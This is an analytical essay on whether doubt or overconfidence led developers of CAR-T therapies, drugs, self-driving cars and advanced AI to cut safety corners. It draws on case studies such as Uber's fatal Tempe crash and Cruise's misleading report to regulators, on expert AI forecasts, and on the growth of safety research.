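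CAR-T cells can multiply between 100-fold and 100,000-fold inside the body, according to *Biomarkers of cytokine release syndrome and neurotoxicity related to CAR-T cell therapy*. A doctor therefore can't fully control the dose. The most dangerous side effects tend to come from the treatment working. As the cells attack the cancer, they can trigger cytokine release syndrome, a large release of inflammatory signals. *Novel immunotherapies for adult patients with B-lineage acute lymphoblastic leukemia* reports that the syndrome is severe in about 30 percent of patients.

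Doctors found a treatment for cytokine release syndrome only after the T-cell therapy that causes it had started to work. In 2012, six-year-old Emily Whitehead nearly died of the syndrome in a Philadelphia trial. Tests showed very high levels of the immune signal interleukin-6, so her doctors tried tocilizumab, an arthritis drug that blocks it. She recovered within days, and her leukaemia disappeared. Researchers could hardly have planned this treatment years earlier, when nobody knew which signal would matter or whether the engineered cells would multiply.

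By 2016 Novartis, Kite and Juno Therapeutics were racing to win the first approval for a CAR-T therapy. Juno was testing its leading product, JCAR015, in adults whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. By early July three patients had died of brain swelling, and the FDA stopped the trial. Juno blamed fludarabine, a chemotherapy drug it gave patients before the cells, and in less than a week the FDA let the trial resume without it. Two more patients died of brain swelling that November. *Clinical development of CAR T cells* concludes that these deaths ruled out the preparatory drugs as the cause. Juno stopped the trial again and abandoned JCAR015 in 2017.

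Brain swelling killed about one in eight of the trial's 38 patients. *The Advent of CAR T-Cell Therapy for Lymphoproliferative Neoplasms* reports that investigators later suspected that the cells had multiplied very rapidly early on, which may have released enough inflammatory signals to damage the blood-brain barrier. The precise cause is still unknown.

The quick restart suggests the company was in a hurry, and in hindsight the explanation for the deaths needed more testing. But the race is not the only possible reason for restarting quickly. Adults with this leukaemia often have only months to live, so a long pause could also have led to deaths. Novartis and Kite were under the same competitive pressure, and their trials had not reported a similar cluster of deaths. Both companies also commonly gave patients fludarabine before the cell treatment.

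The two rivals kept going and won FDA approval in 2017, but their treatments were still dangerous. *CAR T-Cell Therapy* reports 18 deaths among patients who had received CD19 therapies by 2018, and significant side effects in up to a third of patients. The FDA initially allowed only specially certified hospitals to give the two products, required them to keep tocilizumab on hand, and told the companies to follow patients for 15 years. In 2024 it required warnings that patients might develop new T-cell cancers, a risk that the short trials before approval were poorly suited to detect.

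Juno moved on to JCAR017, another product it was already testing. *Current status and perspective of CAR-T and CAR-NK cell therapy trials* describes JCAR017 as differing from the earlier product in its fixed ratio of two kinds of T cell, the internal signal that activates them, and a marker that might let doctors kill the cells with another drug. The FDA approved it in 2021, more than three years after the first two CAR-T therapies.

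Juno therefore lost its lead because its product was unsafe, which gave it and its rivals a strong commercial reason to be careful. The patients died within days of treatment, in a trial that a regulator was watching, so the company couldn't easily leave others to bear the consequences. The episode is weak evidence that competition shortens safety work, but it shows that there may be no warning window when the first use that can do serious harm is also part of the test of feasibility.

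### Selling a drug before the proof is complete

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can start selling a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they fail.

Accelerated approval gets promising drugs to dying patients sooner. It also shortens the wait that puts companies off some kinds of research, which is why Budish and colleagues favour surrogate endpoints where they are valid. But a tumour can shrink without the patient living any longer. *Development of PD-1 and PD-L1 inhibitors as a form of cancer immunotherapy* lists three phase 3 trials of immunotherapies that missed their main goals after promising earlier results, some of which had led to early approval.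 One of these trials did not show that Roche's drug atezolizumab extended the lives of patients with advanced bladder cancer. Roche withdrew that use of the drug in the United States in 2021, five years after its accelerated approval. A drug may still work even if a trial of it fails, because the trial's design or choice of patients may have been at fault.

Under the FDA's accelerated approval rules, some of the evidence about a drug's benefits and harms comes after the company has started selling it. The company then has less reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly, and patients have less reason to join one if their doctor can prescribe the drug anyway. This is probably the point in drug development where postponed work is most likely never to get done. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated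 approval.

### When doctors believed too soon

In the 1980s and 1990s, many women with breast cancer had a dangerous treatment because their doctors were too confident in it. Higher doses of chemotherapy can kill more cancer cells, but very high doses also destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood. Doctors therefore took marrow or blood stem cells from a patient, gave her several times the usual dose, and then returned the cells.

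The first patients seemed to live longer than women who had received ordinary chemotherapy in the past. But doctors had selected women who were fit enough to survive the procedure, and those women would probably have lived longer anyway.

The phases of drug testing didn't protect women who had high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for breast cancer, because the FDA had already approved the drugs at lower doses and does not generally control how doctors use approved drugs. Some insurers refused to pay for the unproven treatment, and patients sued. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against the insurer Health Net, which had refused to cover the treatment for Nelene Fox before she died of the disease. Several states then required insurers to cover the treatment. Tens of thousands of women had it, most of them outside randomised trials. This slowed the trials, because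 few women would accept an even chance of being assigned ordinary chemotherapy when they could get a transplant elsewhere.

The first large randomised trials of the transplants reported results in 1999. Only one showed a striking benefit. It was run by Werner Bezwoda, a South African oncologist, and investigators found the next year that he had misrepresented his work. In an American trial of about 200 women whose cancer had spread, 32 percent of those who had the transplant were alive after three years, compared with 38 percent of those who had ordinary chemotherapy. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial produced no evidence that the transplants helped. Doctors largely stopped using them for breast cancer.

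Doubt about whether the treatment would work can't explain this failure, because the doctors and patients who chose it mostly believed it worked. Insurers did doubt it, but they also stood to save money by not covering it, and juries and state legislatures overruled them. More doubt among doctors would probably have protected patients, because doctors would have had a reason to test the treatment before offering it widely.

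## Self-driving cars: did doubt or overconfidence lead developers to cut corners?

Many developers of self-driving cars were confident too early. In 2016 Ford promised large numbers of taxis without steering wheels by 2021. In 2017 General Motors planned to have driverless taxis in big cities by 2019. Both companies later gave up on driverless taxis. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project, now runs about 4,000 of them.

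### From the desert to the city

On 13 March 2004, fifteen driverless vehicles set off across the Mojave Desert for a $1 million prize from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The course was 142 miles long, and the best vehicle got stuck after about seven. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In 2007, six finished a race through a mock town with other traffic.

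Evidence of feasibility rarely arrives as quickly as it did with the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, but large investments took another decade. Google started its project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the winning team. GM bought the startup Cruise in March 2016, Uber bought the self-driving truck company Otto that August, and Ford committed $1 billion to the startup Argo AI in February 2017. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, counted about $80 billion of investments and takeovers between August 2014 and June 2017. Better image recognition had made the goal look closer, but no single experiment set off these deals. The companies seem to have been reacting partly to each other's commitments, as in Weeds' model. They also expected a market that could eventually be worth trillions of dollars, according to New York Times reporting in Autofile, a motor trade magazine.

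Then several of the largest investors left. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in October 2022, and Ford's chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Apple dropped its car project in February 2024 after about ten years. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

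Waymo was growing quickly by then. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*). In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion more in September. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

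Its rivals are growing too. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, reported 250,000 fully driverless rides in the last week of October 2025. Pony.ai, also Chinese, had 961 robotaxis that November and planned to have over 3,000 by the end of 2026. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in every car, and began giving some rides without an employee in January 2026.

### How far does a car have to drive to prove itself?

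A car that can drive itself around Phoenix may still be unable to drive in a Boston snowstorm. Waymo makes a detailed map of each area before it offers rides there, and its cars can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations. By October 2026, the company was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*), but the size of the service varied widely. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars and 330 square miles of coverage in San Francisco, but just over 50 cars and 50 square miles in Houston (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). Even in cities it already serves, Waymo adds territory in pieces (for example, Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

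Proof of safety is also a matter of degree because serious crashes are rare. If a car has *r* crashes per mile on average, its chance of driving *m* miles without a crash is e^(−*rm*). This falls to 5 percent when *m* is about 3/*r*, so a car that drives that far without a crash is probably safer than one that averages *r* crashes per mile. The table applies this rule to human crash rates. The first two rates come from Waymo's safety data for the cities where it operates, and the third comes from a 2016 calculation by RAND, an American research institute.

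| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles needed | When Waymo had driven that far without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | around the start of 2023 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | first half of 2024 |
| Death | about 0.011 | 275 million | not quite by June 2026 |

The distances are minimums, because a car that crashes must be driven further to show that it is safe. In 2018, when Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, nobody had driven enough miles to know whether any driverless car was as safe as a human driver. A smooth 20-mile demonstration ride provided almost no evidence of safety.

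### What happened in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. An operator was sitting behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

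The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle. Each time the category changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators regularly encountered such pedestrians, and its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

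With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold off hard braking for one second because false alarms could make the car brake violently. By then, the car could no longer stop in time, and the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a crash, so it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel too late.

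Several safeguards could have prevented the death:

- Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, it would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.
- Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier.
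- A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.
- Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no full-time safety manager and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber test-car crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. It also cited as contributing factors Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking drugs. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing, and federal guidance was voluntary.

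Uber's later changes suggest that it could have fixed much of this earlier. By the time it resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on, put two operators back in each car, and stopped delaying emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

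### Was Uber under pressure to show progress?

Uber told the NTSB that it had moved to one operator per car to put more test cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made the job simpler. Much of the other evidence about pressure comes from journalists, and some comes from anonymous employees.

Uber was far behind its rivals. Its cars in Arizona were struggling to go 13 miles before a human had to step in, while Cruise's averaged 1,250 miles in California and Waymo's 5,600, according to an Ars Technica article quoted by The Lowdown Blog (2018). The companies drove on different roads and didn't all count interventions the same way, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Uber nevertheless planned to start a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018 (Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*).

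Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, had considered closing the self-driving unit, according to a New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). The unit's managers wanted to impress him with a ride around April 2018. A 2018 Business Insider investigation, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, describes how they prepared. In November 2017, a product manager asked for no more than one "bad experience", such as a sudden jerk, per ride at a big public demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, engineers emailed colleagues that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own.

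The email gave safety as the reason, since sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers. One employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that managers weakened the brakes to please their boss. There is better evidence that they were warned. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, emailed executives that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that some operators seemed poorly trained. Corbett (2018) reports in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that Uber later discussed his concerns in an internal safety review.

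In the race models, doubt makes developers slow down. The accounts suggest that a funder's doubt can instead harm safety by making developers hurry, an effect the models leave out. Managers whose funder doubts them have a reason to produce a convincing demonstration quickly, whatever they believe themselves. This seems to have happened at Uber, where the person who controlled the money had doubts.

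### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi's software misclassified the second impact as a side collision and began to pull the car over (Fortune, 2024). The car dragged the woman 20 feet and seriously injured her.

Cruise then met regulators and tried to show them a video of the crash. Technical problems kept some regulators from seeing the dragging, and Cruise's staff did not mention it, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Later that month California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The company stopped its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff.

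A law firm paid by Cruise investigated for three months and found that the company had not intentionally misled regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But ten months later, Cruise accepted a federal criminal charge of giving the road safety regulator a false record with intent to influence its investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 to avoid prosecution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. California's utilities regulator fined it another $112,500, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports, and the federal road safety regulator fined it $1.5 million.

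These sums were tiny for a company that had cost GM billions. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it had staked its business on growing quickly. It first tested without a driver in late 2020, three years after Waymo, yet both companies passed a million driverless miles in early 2023. In August 2023 California allowed both to charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state asked Cruise to halve its fleet there.

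No published evidence shows that haste caused the software's mistake in October. Haste more plausibly explains why the company said nothing about the dragging, since it had much to lose if regulators stopped its expansion.

### Are driverless cars safer than people?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 1,024 crashes with a reported injury. Its cars had about 183, or 82 percent fewer. They had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

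The human figures come from police reports and mileage records for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little to compare, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. It doesn't do this for serious injuries, so that comparison may make human drivers look safer than they are. The comparisons include all crashes, whoever was at fault.

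Waymo pays for this research, and its staff do most of it. An earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The law requires Waymo to report its crashes to the federal government, and the company publishes the data so that others can check the results. The main danger is therefore that Waymo chooses a favourable comparison, rather than that it hides crashes.

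Average human drivers include drunk people and people in old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Empty cars could also distort the results, because they have nobody inside to injure, and Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now have no passenger. But crashes in which an airbag went off, which don't depend on passengers, were also 82 percent less common. The comparison covers five areas with little snow, and Waymo hasn't been able to adjust it for the time of day.

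None of this shows how often driverless cars kill people. Waymo says it has too few miles to analyse deaths separately. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Cars that were twice as safe would have one or two, and chance could easily hide the difference. The few deaths are also hard to interpret. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

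### Three explanations for the failures

If the failures came from a rush that began once somebody had shown that driverless cars worked, developers should have become careless only after that point. Uber doesn't fit this pattern well. It removed its second operators at about the time Waymo began testing without drivers near Phoenix, in late 2017, but its own cars were still far from ready. Cruise fits better, because its cars already worked well enough to carry passengers in San Francisco and it was expanding fast.

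Overconfidence explains why companies set such early dates. It doesn't fully explain Uber's behaviour on the road, since engineers there told Business Insider they knew that the software was immature and that it had trouble predicting where pedestrians would go. Senior managers may have been more optimistic, but people sure of success have less reason to worry about a demonstration for the boss.

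The differences between the firms matter most, since Uber and Waymo both tested in Arizona under the same loose rules and were competing for the same prize. In 2013 Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, let employees use a highway system that needed supervision. Cameras showed them playing with their phones and even falling asleep. Google learned that people stop paying attention when a car drives itself, so it dropped that product and concentrated on cars that needed no human supervision. Five years later, Uber relied on a single person in each test car to stay alert.

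It is harder to say why the firms differed. Uber was far behind, which fits the experiment described earlier in which players who fell behind took more risks, but Cruise was a close second. Money may matter more, since Waymo's parent company could pay for years of research out of Google's advertising profits, while Uber was making heavy losses and preparing to sell shares to the public. Three companies are too few to separate these causes.

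### What did Waymo's patience cost?

Waymo took eight years to begin tests with nobody at the wheel, and did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020. It earned little during that time, and Cruise briefly looked likely to overtake it. For more than a year after October 2023, Waymo had little competition in most of the American market.

Going slowly may also have harmed people outside the company. At its current crash rates, every million miles that Waymo drives in place of people prevents about three injury crashes. Waymo's safety page cites RAND modelling which found that releasing cars slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That supports an earlier start only if the earlier cars were already safer than people. In a separate paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85 percent fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.14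 million driverless miles, to October 2023, so the company could perhaps have expanded somewhat sooner. The same argument doesn't justify Uber's conduct, because its cars needed human help every few miles.

Waymo's caution may not last either. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. It reportedly plans to increase its fleet fivefold in 14 months, and competitors are now close behind in several cities.

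### How the three claims fare

Doubt did not clearly reduce safety work more than it reduced research. The two overlap for self-driving cars, because a car that can't avoid pedestrians doesn't work. Developers can still save money by doing less to protect the public during tests, and Uber did so while it was publicly confident. It spent more on those protections after its fatal 2018 crash, when its prospects looked worst. Outside scrutiny probably explains that increase better than any change in Uber's confidence.

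The claim that doubt lifts suddenly fits the desert races of 2004 and 2005 but little of what happened afterwards. Companies first invested heavily about ten years after the races, left the field when city driving proved harder than they had expected, and returned as Waymo showed that its cars worked in one city after another.

A company that enters late and wants to catch up can have too little time to put safeguards in place, even when the industry as a whole has had plenty. Twelve and a half years passed between the first successful desert race and Herzberg's death, but Uber founded its self-driving unit only in 2015. After the crash, it estimated that a full safety management system would take four to five years to put in place. Arizona could have made Uber wait until its safeguards were ready, as drug regulators do, but chose not to.

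## Advanced AI: did doubt hold back safety work, and what happened as it faded?

Developers of self-driving cars mostly expected success too soon, but people forecasting AI as a whole have recently underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

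Most of those errors concern timing, and few surveys have asked experts whether they doubt that human-level AI is feasible at all.

### Half a century of expert opinion

The founders of AI research conjectured in 1955 that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and promises of human-level AI within a few decades soon followed. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the most common answer, given by 25 percent, was more than 50 years. Its percentages add up to only 62, so the poll is a rough guide.

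In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of the field for the British government. British funding then fell sharply. A second downturn came in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in programs that applied hand-written rules. Research shrank in both downturns but continued.

In 2006, 123 people at a conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent answered "never" and another 41 percent "more than 50 years". So about four in five had a reason to put off safety work, but only half of them doubted that the goal was feasible.

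Six years later, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 experts by what year AI would have a 50 percent chance of being able to do most human jobs. Only 4.1 percent ticked "never". The drop from 41 percent exaggerates how much doubt had faded, because doing most jobs is an easier goal than simulating every aspect of intelligence, and 72 of the 170 had attended conferences devoted to general AI or its risks. Some answers were also inconsistent, since nearly 18 percent said no research method would ever contribute to the goal, far more than the 4.1 percent who ticked "never".

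The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that polls people who publish at leading AI conferences. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Even odds of human-level AI by | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
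| 2006 | 123 conference participants | – | 41% |
| 2012–13 | 170 experts from four groups | 2040 | 4.1% |
| 2016 | 352 AI authors | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 AI authors | 2060 | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | 2047 | – |

The surveys of AI researchers cannot be used to measure doubt about whether advanced AI is feasible. Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted these with a curve that always reaches 100 percent eventually. The dates also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, participants asked for a year for each probability gave even odds within 17 years, while those asked for a probability for each year gave even odds within 34. The date for even odds was 2047 when the question was about automating every task, but 2116 when it was about automating every occupation.

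Many researchers have doubted current methods more than they have doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll of 475 members of the main American AI association, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who holds that view can believe AGI is feasible and still expect safety research on today's systems to be wasted, because they think the dangerous system will be of a different kind.

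### What moved the forecasts?

The expected date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the last two. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the 2024 round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Progress was soon faster than that round had forecast, too. Its median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not have large effects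 on employment or economic output by then.

The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes AI taking over AI research unusually fast, revises its forecasts every few months. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had been slower than predicted, at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The researchers later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

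The forecasts then jumped in November. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent, even in their most aggressive forecast.

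All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Much of this depends on one estimate of the speed-up at one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

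None of these forecasters doubted feasibility, so the November jump in their forecasts was only about timing. The underlying progress looks smoother than the forecasts. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 before that, without any very large jumps. The claim that doubt lifts suddenly therefore fits expectations about timing fairly well, but doubt about feasibility seems to have faded over decades, and no single experiment ended it.

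### Did doubters neglect safety?

Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Many specialists therefore saw a serious danger in 1972, but nearly thirty years passed before anyone founded an organisation devoted to it. The Singularity Institute, which opened in 2000, originally aimed to speed AI up. Failure to see the danger can't fully explain the delay. Researchers may have thought human-level AI impossible or too distant, or they may have had nothing to work on, since they could learn little from the computers of 1972 about how a dangerous machine would behave.

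Later estimates of the field's size are rough. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that spending on reducing the gravest risks from AI was roughly $10 million in 2017 and $50 million in 2020. In 2022 it estimated that about 400 people worked on the problem. Stephen McAleese, by adding up staff at safety organisations, also arrived at about 400 for 2022, and at about 1,100 for 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that the number of AI safety papers published each year grew 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, and that such papers made up about 2 percent of AI research.

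| Measure | Change | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million (2017) to $50 million (2020) | Company spending that outsiders can't see |
| People | 400 (2022) to 1,100 (2025) | People who do safety work part-time or in product teams |
| Papers | About four times as many in 2022 as in 2017 | Unpublished company research |

Safety's share of AI research depends heavily on the definitions used. To find people for their survey, O'Donovan and colleagues identified 165,226 authors of AI papers from 2020 to early 2024. 400 safety researchers are about 0.2 percent of that group, a tenth of safety's share of papers. The paper count includes research on making ordinary systems reliable, while the count of safety researchers covers only people trying to prevent a catastrophe. The 165,226 authors also include students and scientists who merely use AI.

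Money is just as hard to classify. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety research, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. The annual $10 million equalled the estimated funding for the whole AI safety field in 2017, but OpenAI was also trying to build AGI.

If doubt reduces safety work more than it reduces AI research overall, safety's share of research should rise as belief rises. Between 2017 and 2022, the share rose but belief hardly changed. Safety papers quadrupled in those five years, while AI papers of all kinds less than tripled over the longer period from 2010 to 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Respondents to the 2016 and 2022 surveys predicted almost the same date for human-level AI. A few committed donors probably explain the growth in spending better than any change in average opinion. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016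 that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, and he thought that was enough to act on.

After 2022, belief that advanced AI is feasible rose quickly, and safety's share of staff and spending seems to have fallen. McAleese's count of people working on AI safety grew less than threefold in three years, while OpenAI's staff grew about eightfold, from about 375 in January 2023 to more than 3,000 by mid-2025. This comparison is rough, because many OpenAI employees sell or support products and some work on safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and nobody has announced anything comparable for safety.

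The claim therefore fits the decades before 2000, when research continued with almost no safety work, but it fits later years poorly. Once AI began to earn money, the large potential reward attracted investment faster than safety work could grow, much as higher metal prices raised injuries in American mines. Grace and colleagues found that published AI researchers broadly agreed that research on reducing risks deserved more priority. In O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey, though, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, and 4 percent named alignment and control, the problem of making AI do what people intend. Far more named malicious use or misinformation, which safety work in the broad sense also covers.

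### The people who believed first

The people who took human-level AI seriously when most researchers didn't were often the first to pay for safety work, and several of them also started the race to build it.

- Shane Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and in 2011 called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". The year before, he had co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google.
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave money to the Singularity Institute and helped found two research centres on catastrophic risk. He also invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round.
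- Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research in January 2015, co-founded OpenAI that December and started a rival, xAI, in 2023.
- Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of research questions, in 2016. He left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

Their early safety work supports the idea that doubt was holding other people back. But they also show that belief can speed up both research and safety work, and that people may enter a race because they fear a careless rival. Musk and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because they worried about Google controlling the technology.

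*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The others are that AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that somebody else is already racing or soon will be. Doubt that AGI is feasible soon would weaken the whole argument. So if early safety advocates convinced people that AGI was possible and dangerous, they may also have encouraged some of them to build it.

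Doubt hasn't stopped investors either. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI raised the largest private funding round in the history of technology while researchers still disputed whether AGI was feasible. He argues that uncertainty helps sustain investment, because nobody can disprove a promise set in an undefined future. Revenue is a simpler explanation for at least the later investment. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd. An investor can therefore profit from the products without believing in AGI, whereas protection against a future AGI earns nothing until somebody needs it.

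### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's managers declared a "code red". In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google planned to speed up its reviews of new AI products and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing them. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began selling Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed.

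Doubt about feasibility may have had little to do with the scramble that followed ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT used a slightly improved version of a model that OpenAI was already selling to programmers. Google was surprised by how many people wanted it. Rivals rushed because a competitor had found a market, which is closer to Weeds' explanation for research waves than to Choi's.

Some evidence suggests that testing got shorter. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

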